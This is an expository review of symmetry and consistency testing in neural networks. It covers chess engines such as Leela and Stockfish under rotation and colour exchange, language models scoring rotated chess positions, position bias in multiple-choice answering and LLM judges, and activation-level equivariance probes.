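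The other assumption, that the right answer has the symmetry, matters even more. A handwritten 0 is still a 0 after a half turn, but a 6 looks like a 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) derives a lower bound on the error that such a false symmetry forces on a classifier. If 6s and 9s were equally common and exact half turns of each other, a classifier that ignored half turns would get at least half of them wrong. In Adly's clearest finding, networks that averaged over the right number of rotations, but at the wrong angles, did worse than networks with no symmetry built in. For tasks that have a symmetry only approximately, *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache, 2023) relates the best amount of equivariance error in the model to the amount in the data.

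### What the outputs leave undecided

A symmetry test can reveal errors, but passing it doesn't show that a network is accurate. A function that returns 0.3 for every position passes because its variance is zero and all its error lies in (m − y)², which the test can't measure. A trained network that misjudges a certain arrangement of stones equally badly in all eight orientations also passes. An average of several networks can pass even when the individual networks fail, so a tester who saw only the mean prediction of the networks that Gerken and Kessel studied would miss the individual networks' violations.

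Trained networks with lower equivariance error tend to be more accurate. Gruver and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across 410 image classifiers. But larger models, more data and better training methods also reduced equivariance error, so the correlation doesn't show that removing violations would make a given classifier more accurate. It also doesn't guarantee that any individual network with low equivariance error is accurate.

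A test that finds a violation doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. In the example, one output is 0.60 and the other seven lie between 0.10 and 0.20. The majority is good evidence against the 0.60 only if the errors are fairly independent, and all eight outputs come from the same weights. If the right value is 0.60, the other seven are wrong. Averaging would still reduce the mean squared error over the orbit from 0.185 to 0.160, but it would replace the only correct output with 0.20. Identifying the wrong outputs takes other evidence, such as a much deeper search.

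Measuring a violation also doesn't show what caused it. A program that uses chance can give different outputs for the same input, so a tester should repeat the same input as a control. Fluri and colleagues did this with language models that forecast events, asking the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the large violations they had found by rewording questions. If the control rules out chance, the violation could still come from a small fitting error or from a rule that the network learned for only some orientations.

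The average gap can be low even if a few rare gaps are very large. If 200,000 random positions contain no gap above a given size, a tester can be 95 percent confident that such gaps occur in fewer than about 1 in 67,000 positions drawn the same way. That is reassuring if future positions will come from the same source, but much less so if an opponent can choose them or the network will meet unfamiliar inputs. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and the largest errors on medical images, which were unlike both.

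Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that searched for large gaps. The share of positions with a gap above 0.5 rose from 0.05 percent to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent, while the share above 0.05 fell from 15 percent to about 9 percent. The search shows that large violations exist and how hard they are to find, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary play.

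## Testing chess engines

Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero 400 visits per position in their main tests. That is a small search by tournament standards, but they consider it enough for superhuman play.

The researchers tested colour exchange on 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. They tested rotations and reflections on 200,000 random pawnless boards with four pieces on each side, and recorded the largest gap between Leela's evaluations within each set of equivalent boards. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, this gap exceeded 0.05 on 20.2 percent of the boards and 0.5 on 0.09 percent, or about 180 boards. Under colour exchange, the gap exceeded 0.05 in only 0.4 percent of positions and never exceeded 0.75. Switching to an equivalent board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points.

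Mistakes this large can lose games. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move lets White checkmate. This example comes from the recommended-move test, which compares successive positions instead of symmetric ones, but it shows the same kind of error.

### Why colour exchange causes fewer violations in Leela

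Leela's developers built most of the colour symmetry into the network's input. *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess* (Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave) describes the classic version of this input, a stack of 112 planes. The first six planes mark the pieces of the player to move, whether White or Black, and the next six mark the opponent's. *encoding_simple.py*, a script that prepares positions for Leela's networks, also flips the board when it lists Black's legal moves, and uses one plane to record whether Black is to move. The network therefore receives almost the same input for a position and its colour exchange. The side-to-move plane may account for some of the remaining 0.4 percent.

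This input doesn't account for rotations, so the network has to learn them from examples, and ordinary chess provides misleading ones. A white rook on the seventh rank is usually strong because it attacks pawns that haven't moved. Without pawns, the seventh rank is no better than the second rank or the b-file, but a network that has learned to rate a rook there highly may still do so.

The network also saw few such boards in training. Leela trains on games it plays against itself, and strong players rarely exchange all 16 pawns while each keeps three pieces besides the king. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, found a related pattern in endgames of queen against rook. Leela's network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate, counted in half-moves, was rare. They measured rarity among all such endgames, not among Leela's training games, so this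 is only indirect evidence about the effect of training exposure.

Comparing eight versions instead of two also raises the failure rate, but probably not enough to explain the difference. If the gaps come from occasional misjudged versions, eight versions should produce about four times as many failures, raising the rate from 0.4 percent to 1.6 percent, still far below 20.2 percent. The input and the unfamiliar boards must account for most of the difference, but the two tests used different positions, so they can't show how much each contributes. Applying colour exchange to the pawnless boards would help, because if gaps remained rare there, unfamiliarity alone could not explain the higher rate.

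Leela's developers have also tried to give trivially equivalent positions the same network input, through an optional training format announced in the release notes for version 0.25 (quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*). The network that Fluri and colleagues tested probably did not use such a format for pawnless boards, because rotations should then have failed about as rarely as colour exchange, and they failed more often.

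### How much search helps

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured this with the recommended-move test on positions from master games. With a single visit, which uses the network alone, 53.9 percent of positions had a gap above 0.05 and 3.2 percent had one above 0.5. At 100 visits, the figures were 31.5 and 0.07 percent. Even a short search removes most of the large gaps, but it removes a smaller share of the small ones.

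Between 400 and 3,200 visits, an eightfold increase, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The decline is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so the failure rate is roughly

failure rate ∝ N^(−b)

where N is the number of visits. For gaps above 0.05, a threefold drop gives b = log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53. Halving the number of these gaps therefore takes nearly four times as many visits. For gaps above 0.25, b is about 0.9. Some of the gaps above 0.05 may not be errors at all, since the value can drift slightly even after a perfect move.

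Extra search seems to help less with rotations than with the recommended-move test. Between 400 and 1,600 visits, the share of random pawnless boards with a gap above 0.05 fell from 20.2 to 15.0 percent, while failures of the recommended-move test fell from 19.5 to 10.5 percent. One likely reason is that every board in the search tree also lacks pawns, so the network's errors recur instead of cancelling.

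### Breeding positions with large gaps

At 1,600 visits, only about 5 of 50,000 random boards had a gap above 0.75. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find more. It starts with 1,000 random boards and scores each by the gap between the board and the same board rotated 180 degrees. It selects high-scoring boards, swaps pieces between pairs of them and then changes each board slightly, for instance by moving or replacing a piece. After up to 20 generations, it starts again with new random boards, and it stops once it has examined 50,000 boards in total.

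The first run found gaps above 0.75 on about 45 boards, nine times as many as random sampling. The second found about 100 such boards, and a gap above 1, larger than any in the random sample. These counts probably overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because boards bred from the same parents can share the same error. Using such a board to beat Leela would be much harder than finding it, because an opponent would have to reach it by legal moves.

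The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling did. This may be because the algorithm favours sharp positions, where Leela either finds the decisive line in both orientations or misses it in one. Random sampling may also have had more chances to register a small gap, since the algorithm considered only half turns, while the random sample may have counted the largest gap over all eight orientations.

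### Stockfish at equal strength

Fluri and colleagues repeated the tests on Stockfish 15.1, both with its neural network and with its older, hand-written formula. To make the engines comparable, they adjusted how many positions Stockfish examined per move until it scored about evenly against Leela over at least 1,000 games. This took about 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. They then tested the formula again at 81,000 positions, where it is much weaker.

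| Engine | Positions examined | Test | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela | 400 | Colour exchange | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Stockfish, network | 81,000 | Rotation and reflection | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Stockfish, network | 81,000 | Colour exchange | 25.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Stockfish, formula | 4.1 million | Rotation and reflection | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
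| Stockfish, formula | 4.1 million | Colour exchange | 16.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Stockfish, formula | 81,000 | Rotation and reflection | 25.9% | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Stockfish, formula | 81,000 | Colour exchange | 25.8% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Engines of equal strength can clearly differ in consistency, but part of the difference comes from how they score positions. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it finds a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish's converted score reaches those values as soon as a win is likely enough. This exaggerates Stockfish's large gaps and may also explain why it has few small gaps on pawnless boards. Random boards often leave pieces undefended, so one side is winning, and Stockfish scores both versions at the end of the scale unless it misses the win in one of them.

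At 81,000 positions, the network and the formula failed at almost the same rate under colour exchange, 25.0 and 25.8 percent. Since the two evaluations are very different, the violations probably come from the search they share. On pawnless boards the rates were 7.5 percent for the network and 25.9 percent for the formula, so the evaluation clearly matters there. Fluri and colleagues read the whole experiment as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation does. That conclusion fits the results for colour exchange better than those for rotations.

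### Are Stockfish's violations faults?

Méndez and colleagues had raised the same doubts about Stockfish in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023). They applied their relations to more than 40,000 positions, using Stockfish 15 at depth 10, and found violations of every relation. They accepted two scores x and y, in centipawns and with the sign corrected after colour exchange, if they met either of these conditions:

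|x − y| ≤ ε or |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ

The second condition allows for cases such as scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns, where the ratio is only 0.048, because both scores mean that the same side is winning easily. Stockfish scored the position from a Carlsen game at 66 and 217 centipawns. The difference is 151 and the ratio is 0.53, so the pair fails even with loose limits.

Martin and colleagues reran the original tests and got very similar results. They found that 30.9 percent of colour-exchanged pairs failed with ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, and 10.5 percent failed with ε = 100 and δ = 0.5. But they doubted that depth 10 is a fair test of an engine that people normally run for longer. All four titled players they interviewed considered it too shallow, and two of them search to about depth 30 for serious analysis.

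Greater depth alone did not remove the violations. On the original data, contrary to the replicators' expectation, colour exchange failed more often at depths 15 and 20 than at depth 10, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. On the roughly 600 positions from real games in that data, however, going from depth 10 to depth 20 cut the failure rate for colour exchange by an average of 7.7 points. Martin and colleagues also took 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, by players ranging from amateurs to grandmasters. At depth 20, left-right reflection failed in 3.4 percent of cases, averaged across the limits they tried for the allowed difference, and almost never when the limit was above 30 centipawns. Switching to Stockfish 16 lowered the rates further.

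A violation can also come and go as the search deepens. With ε = 25 and δ = 0.25, the two versions of the Carlsen position agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20, agreed at 21, and disagreed again at 22 and 24. They agreed at every depth from 25 to 30, the last one plotted. Martin and colleagues ran 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each and found that both versions of every position eventually settled into agreement. The time limit means that later disagreements can't be ruled out, but the results show that these violations are usually temporary.

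### How the order of moves changes a score

Pure alpha-beta search gives the same score whatever order it examines the moves in, though a good order saves time. Stockfish saves more time by searching moves that come late in the order less deeply and skipping some that look unpromising, so it can miss a strong move. It searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, using the results of each round to order the moves for the next. In the early rounds it has few earlier results to use, so the order depends partly on how the program lists the legal moves.

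That list depends on the names of the squares. Suppose White has pawns on c3 and f3, and Stockfish lists the move from c3 to c4 before the one from f3 to f4. A left-right reflection turns the first move into the one from f3 to f4, which is listed second. If the move from c3 to c4 begins a strong but long combination on the original board, Stockfish may find it there and still miss its reflection at the same depth. Searching deeper gives Stockfish more chances to find the combination on both boards, which is why the scores tend to converge.

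Martin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing Stockfish's code. One version sorted the legal moves by their numerical codes. The other translated each move back to the original board before sorting, so corresponding moves came in the same order in both positions. The team counted a gap as explained by move order only if it shrank to exactly zero.

At depth 10, matching the order explained 95.4 percent of the gaps under colour exchange on random positions and 64.5 percent on Lichess positions without castling. At depth 20, it explained only 10.0 and 4.9 percent. The results for left-right reflection were nearly the same. If a remaining difference of up to 0.4 pawns also counts as explained, the share at depth 20 rises to about half. Deeper searches may depend on orientation in ways that matching the order doesn't control. For example, Stockfish stores earlier results in a table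 of limited size, and equivalent positions occupy different places in it.

The largest gaps occurred when Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version of a position but not in the other. This happened in more than 3 percent of random positions and 0.4 percent of Lichess positions. Matching the order brought the scores within 0.4 pawns in about 45 percent of the random cases and 60 percent of the Lichess cases. Martin and colleagues could not explain the rest, which make up about 2 percent of all random positions and 0.2 percent of all Lichess positions.

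They conclude that the violations are "a feature, not a bug", because forcing Stockfish to use matching orders would slow it down without making it play better. That is a reasonable argument against changing the program, but it doesn't make the scores right. Matching the orders wouldn't make them right either, because Stockfish could then miss the same move in both versions. For someone analysing a game, a large gap between the two scores at a given depth is a useful warning that they are not yet stable.

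### Testing the network without search

A violation that remains when the engine runs without search must come from its evaluation. Stockfish's network cannot violate left-right or colour symmetry because of how its input is built. In Stockfish's source code from 2022, the input lists each piece together with the square of the king, once from each player's point of view. If that player's king is on one of the files a to d, the program mirrors the board so that the king is on e to h. A position, its left-right reflection and its colour exchange therefore all produce the same input. If the engine gives them different scores, the cause must be outside the network, and the evidence on move order points to the search.

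This conclusion doesn't extend to quarter turns, which change the network's input. A later version of Stockfish with a larger network uses the same input features, so it has the same guarantee, but other engines may not have it. Jahn's *Devlog of Leorik* describes adding this kind of mirroring to the engine Leorik because a plain network treats a position and its reflection as different.

For Leela, the same test would take one visit for each orientation of a pawnless board. Fluri and colleagues published single-visit results only for the recommended-move test, which show that the network's values are often inconsistent from one position to the next but don't measure how much they change under rotation. If the single-visit gaps on rotated boards were large and shrank with more visits, the network would be causing them and the search would be partly correcting them. Small gaps that grew with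 more visits would instead mean that the search was creating them. The first outcome is more likely, given how the results for colour exchange and rotation differ at the same 400 visits.

### Checking against the true result

Locating the source of a violation still doesn't show which evaluation is wrong, but endgame tablebases do for positions with few pieces. These databases list the result of every position under perfect play, and they cover all endgames with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Haque and colleagues used one to check Leela on all the non-trivial endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it gave up a win or turned a draw into a loss.

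In the six kinds of four-piece endgame tested, which contain about 20.6 million positions, a strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search. With 400 rounds of search it made 714, about 67 times fewer. In the three-piece endgames it made five mistakes without search and none with it. An early network, after only 60 updates from random play, made far more mistakes both with and without search.

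Some of the remaining mistakes show how an error in the value estimate can lead the search to the wrong move. In one position, advancing a pawn to d4 wins, and the network's policy correctly ranked that move slightly ahead of a king move that only draws. But the network gave the king move a higher value (0.146 against 0.105), and Leela chose it with up to 1,600 rounds of search. The search did not reach far enough to confirm the win until about 2,200 rounds, and Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 rounds on. In another position, both the policy and the value favoured a drawing move, and Leela needed about 12,000 rounds to find a win.

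These results support both sides of the argument about chess engines. The network makes real errors, and whether they affect the move depends on whether the search stops early. Search doesn't always improve the move, either. In the first example, 1,600 rounds of search gave a worse move than the policy alone.

Haque and colleagues treated symmetric positions as one, so they tested each endgame in a single orientation. They left the consistency of symmetric positions and the accuracy of the value estimate for later work. Their method would be straightforward to combine with that of Fluri and colleagues, whose pawnless boards had eight pieces, one too many for the tablebases. With three pieces on each side instead of four, a tester could compare Leela's evaluations of all eight orientations with the true result. This would identify the wrong evaluations and give the error of their average.

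The same experiment would be useful on newer engines, and Martin and colleagues suggest transformer-based ones as a target for further metamorphic testing. Leela has since adopted transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Mathiot and colleagues report that they substantially improved on its earlier convolutional networks. Greater strength doesn't guarantee greater consistency, as the comparison of Leela with Stockfish shows, so the violation rates for the older network may not apply to its successors. Some transformer-based engines choose moves without any search, so the order of moves in a search could not explain their violations.

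## Testing language models

Language models receive a chess position as text and usually evaluate it without search. Rotating the board 180 degrees is easy for a person to picture, but it rearranges almost the whole line of FEN the model reads. Hu and colleagues measured how well six models from late 2025 handled this rotation and some milder transformations.

### Six models on equivalent positions

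Hu and colleagues prompted each model to check that the position was legal and then score it in centipawns from White's point of view. The model had to withhold the score if the position was illegal and could withhold it if unsure. The seven test sets had 500 items each, with reference scores from Stockfish 16.1. In four of the sets, each item paired a position with an equivalent version. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if, after correcting the sign for colour exchange, its two scores differed by at most 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop. The table gives the share of all 500 pairs that met this loose standard.

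| Model | Half turn | Colour exchange | Left-right reflection | FEN and English description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 71.0% | 73.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 75.4% | 65.2% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 32.2% | 27.2% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 54.2% |

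Every model failed on the half turn, and many of the failures were refusals. Across the six models, 1,367 of the 3,000 answers for rotated positions gave no score. In 1,324 of these, the model called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 it reported that one side had more than one king, although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, placed white kings on both d1 and e1. The same positions drew only 355 refusals before rotation.

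Some of the models that refused also accepted positions that really were illegal, so excessive caution doesn't explain the refusals. DeepSeek Chat gave a score for 279 positions in a separate set of 500 illegal ones, which had faults such as two white kings or a pawn on the first rank.

The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because those positions came from the first 8 to 20 half-moves of real games, when the two sides are usually close to even. Two scores near zero will agree to within 300 centipawns regardless of how the model produced them.

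### How an average hid the failures

Hu and colleagues also calculated the average gap within pairs, and found that it ranked the models misleadingly. The average excluded pairs with a refusal or a score beyond 10,000 centipawns, which amounts to announcing a forced checkmate. For the half turn, this left 366 of the 500 pairs for GPT-5.1 but only 32 for DeepSeek Chat.

The three models had similar numbers of consistent pairs, with 14 for GPT-5.1, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek Chat. GPT-5.1 seems much worse by average gap, at 2,531 centipawns against 997 for DeepSeek Chat and 627 for Claude, but the averages exclude many of the other two models' failures. DeepSeek Chat and Claude announced a checkmate in at least one version of 258 and 274 pairs, respectively, and those failures were left out of their averages. GPT-5.1 mostly gave ordinary scores, so its average included 352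 of its failures.

Counting every pair also has a drawback, because answers can be missing for reasons unrelated to chess. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average gap under reflection, 95 centipawns, but left at least one position unanswered in 109 pairs. Some of those answers may be missing because of failed calls, since 455 of Kimi's calls failed across the whole study, nearly all because of the provider's rate limits. A fair report therefore has to list failed calls separately from refusals.

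### Misreading or misjudging

The half-turn test used pawnless boards that were strange even before rotation, so it differed from the other tests in more than the transformation. Every model's scores were further from Stockfish's on these original boards than on any other set in the comparison, by an average of 453 centipawns for Claude and 1,340 for Grok. Errors that large can easily put two scores more than 300 centipawns apart, even if rotation has no effect.

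Rotation did add to the error, at least for GPT-5.1. Its scores for the original boards differed from Stockfish's by 620 centipawns on average, while Stockfish's two scores for a pair never differed by more than 80. Across the 366 pairs that counted, GPT-5.1's two scores differed by 2,531 on average. Its scores for the rotated boards must therefore have missed Stockfish's by at least 1,600 on average, even if all its errors on the original boards fell in those pairs.

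Lost castling rights are also an unlikely explanation. The reflected positions had lost them more often than the rotated ones, yet the models were far more consistent under reflection.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors begin when the model reads the notation. Reflection reverses the squares within each rank but leaves the ranks in order, whereas a half turn also reverses the order of the ranks. A model trained on ordinary games may lose track of the pieces when White's king appears near the start of the string. The imaginary kings fit this explanation well, because a model that reports a second king has the board wrong before it evaluates the position. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by listing multiple kings first among the faults to check for, but the unrotated boards had the same prompt.

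There is less evidence about answers that gave only a score. GPT-5.1 may have misread the rotated boards without reporting it, or read them correctly and judged them badly. One colour-exchanged pair looks more like an error of judgement. Stockfish scored the two versions at −447 and +425, and Claude gave −450 for both. Claude got the size of the advantage about right but gave it to the wrong side in the second version. Confusion over point of view doesn't explain this, because a score from the point of view of the player to move would have been positive both times.

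Two further tests could separate the explanations. The first would give models the rotated boards as English descriptions, which Hu and colleagues used only for ordinary opening positions. If the models became consistent, the fault would lie mainly in how they read FEN. The second would ask the model to list the pieces, which takes no chess judgement, before scoring the position. The tester would then check the list against the board.

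The study can't show whether models would be more consistent if they reasoned, meaning that they wrote text to work through a problem before answering. Five of the models ran without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned by default and was among the least consistent, but it differs from the others in many ways, and the study didn't test it with reasoning off. The study also ran each model only once on each input, so the results include an unknown amount of random variation.

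### The order of a list

Outside board games, the closest thing to an exact symmetry in a language task is reordering a list. The four options of a multiple-choice question can be listed in 24 orders, and the correct option is the same in all of them unless an option refers to the others ("both of the above").

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this with about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The models answered each question four times, once with the right answer in each of the four places. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, accuracy differed by 15.3 percentage points between the best and worst places. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the difference to 5.1 points. The same phrase cut it from 8.1 to 1.5 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V4, and left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The difference was harder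 to remove in other languages. In Chinese, it was still 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 even with the phrase.

Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length. Order mattered less with thinking on, and they describe such models as nearly immune to its effect. That may hold only for questions with a right answer that reasoning can find. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on choices that depend on preferences, such as attitude to risk. In three of them, written reasoning made the estimated preference for one position several times stronger. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the preference reversed and grew stronger. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the effect of order on Qwen3-8B.

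A broader experiment also found no general benefit from reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for cognitive biases and let the reasoning models use up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) to reason. No model's biases reliably shrank as it reasoned more.

Models can favour an option because of its position in the list or because of its label. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two effects by numbering the options backwards. With as many as 160 options, most models still chose mainly from the early part of the list, so position mattered more than the number.

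### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to compare the outputs of others. Swapping the order of the two outputs should not change which one wins, so this is a symmetry with two versions of each input. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models write summaries of 200 newspaper articles, kept the summaries nearly equal in length, and asked four judge models to choose the better of each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different summary each time. Random choices would produce this result in 50 percent of pairs. The judges' rates ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

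DeepSeek's verdicts followed a pattern, however. When the article came before the summaries, its contradictory verdicts favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the second, and when the article came last, they mostly favoured the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured summary was next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better.

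Letting the judge call a tie, and having it reflect on each criterion first, reduced the disagreement between its verdicts in the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. Part of that reduction comes from abstaining, since a judge that called every pair a tie would give the same verdict in both orders.

Results vary widely between judges and tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark, with built-in reasoning switched off. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4, from 2026, scored 0.083, worse than GPT-4o, from 2024, at 0.045. Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, scored 0.004.

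Qwen3-8B was also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 when given the same input again. Randomness therefore can't explain its bias toward one position, and it would have scored well on a test that only repeats inputs.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. But when it compared pairs of summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once.

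### Renamed variables and reworded questions

Consistently renaming the variables in a program doesn't change what the program does, so renaming is an exact symmetry of computer code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions before and after renaming. The new names were common in real projects but unrelated to the function. Accuracy fell from 99.24 to 98.37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, from 97.20 to 93.88 percent for GPT-5 Nano, and from 99.24 to 75.75 percent for GPT-5.2.

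The study's other results suggest that GPT-5.2 had partly memorised the benchmark. Its accuracy also fell to about 80 percent when the functions stayed the same but received new inputs, and to 76 percent when Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and inputs but added instructions about data types and error messages to the prompt. Three unrelated changes each lowered its score to nearly the same level, so it seems to have been recalling familiar text, though the study doesn't prove this. The study also used each provider's default settings without stating how much the models reasoned, so the comparison with Gemini may partly reflect a difference in the amount of reasoning.

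Average accuracy can also hide violations. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code for checking hardware designs, found that renaming raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points but made 19.5 percent of its previously correct answers wrong. The comparison by Li and colleagues can miss violations in the same way, because a model can be equally accurate wherever the right answer is placed and still change many individual answers.

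Rewording a question is a less exact symmetry. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had one language model reword benchmark problems and another discard versions whose answer differed from the original's, which left about 20 versions per problem. They tested eight open models of moderate size. Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2 percent in every wording.

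The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that had an independent 5 percent chance of failing each of 20 rewordings would get only 36 percent of problems right in all of them. The result also depends on which models screen the rewordings and mark the answers. When Thakur and colleagues replaced both models, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one wording fell from 45.9 to 36.2 percent.

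Rewording also turned wrong answers into right ones. Weak models often gained more right answers than they lost, while strong models lost more than they gained, partly because they had few wrong answers to correct. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found changes in both directions and argues that memorised benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since changing a memorised wording should only make answers worse.

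### Repairing one relation at a time

An early attempt to make language models more consistent shows why it is risky to work on a single relation. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. One test used negation, which works like colour exchange in chess: the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. Another compared four wordings of the same question. A third used Bayes' rule, which requires that

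P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A)

A violation counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on negation, with strong violations in 10.9 percent of cases compared with 52.6 percent. It did only slightly better on Bayes' rule, with 58.8 percent compared with 68.6 percent.

The researchers then changed the prompt to make the model write down the opposite of each question and answer the two together, so that it would work through the same pair whichever version it received. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent for negation, but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent for rewording and from 58.8 to 68.6 percent for Bayes' rule.

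These increases are small in absolute terms. Strong violations rose from 13 to 18 on the rewording test's 104 questions, which could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 also got worse under rewording, from 32 to 43, but it improved on Bayes' rule. The experiment is fair evidence that repairing one relation doesn't repair others, and weaker evidence that it damages them.

Targeting rewording directly did not help either. The researchers told the models to restate each question in a standard form and answer that, but the models did not always give different wordings of a question the same standard form. Strong violations under rewording rose slightly for both models.

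Side effects of this kind aren't inevitable. Suppose that a user asks about an event and its negation in separate queries and combines the answers. If p(a) is the model's answer to question a, and p(not a) its answer to the negated question, the combined forecast is

q(a) = ½ [p(a) + 1 − p(not a)]

Forecasts for a question and its negation now add up to exactly 1. For two wordings a and b of the same question,

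|q(a) − q(b)| ≤ ½ |p(a) − p(b)| + ½ |p(not a) − p(not b)|

so the gap between wordings can't exceed the average of the gaps that the plain and negated questions already had. A new prompt offers no such limit, because it changes how the model arrives at every answer. Combining the answers still doesn't remove the gap between wordings, and a developer who tested only negation would see a perfect score. Testing a repair properly takes relations that played no part in it.

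## Finding where a network loses a symmetry

Hu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-5.1 had misread the rotated boards or misjudged them, because they saw only its answers. A tester with access to the network can also record its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. If the activations for a position and its rotated version correspond in the early layers but not in the later ones, the network has read both boards consistently and the fault arises in a later layer.

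### Comparing activations

The tester runs the network on many pairs of inputs, x and gx, with the same transformation g each time, and stores the activations h(x) and h(gx) of one layer. The next step is to find a map M that turns h(x) into h(gx). Sometimes the architecture suggests one, and otherwise the tester fits it to the pairs. Whatever M fails to explain is the layer's equivariance error, for example

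average of ‖h(gx) − M h(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖h(gx)‖²

Repeating the measurement at every layer gives a profile by depth.

If M leaves the activations unchanged, the layer is invariant, and later layers can't recover the orientation unless a connection bypasses this one. If M rearranges the activations in a fixed way, the layer is equivariant and the orientation is still available, as a Go network's policy requires. If no M works, the layer handles the two versions inconsistently.

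A symmetric layer doesn't guarantee a symmetric output. For example, suppose a network reads a row of three points, where l, m and r are 1 if the left, middle or right point holds a stone and 0 if it doesn't. A layer that computes l and r is equivariant under reflection, which swaps the two numbers. But if the network's output is l + r/2, a stone on the left counts twice as much as one on the right.

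A network's output can also be invariant when one of its layers is not equivariant. Suppose the layer computes l + r and l + m instead. Reflection leaves l + r unchanged but turns l + m into r + m, which can't be calculated from the original two sums. For example, if both sums are 1, r + m may be 0 or 2. The layer is therefore not equivariant, but an output that uses only l + r is exactly invariant.

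### Matching channels in image classifiers

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations called a channel. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, assumed that transforming the image transforms these grids in the same way and may also swap channels. For each channel c they searched for the best match:

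score(c) = largest value over all channels c′ of S( h(gx)_c , g h(x)_c′ )

where S measures the similarity of two grids. Comparing c only with itself gives a stricter score. If the first score is high and the second low, the layer has learned the same feature in several orientations, each in its own channel.

Earlier studies often used cosine similarity for S, but it is high for any two grids with a large positive mean, whatever their patterns. In ResNet-44, a convolutional network, scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations. Using Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean first, reduced this to 0.11. A profile based on cosine similarity would therefore partly show how large the activations are at each depth.

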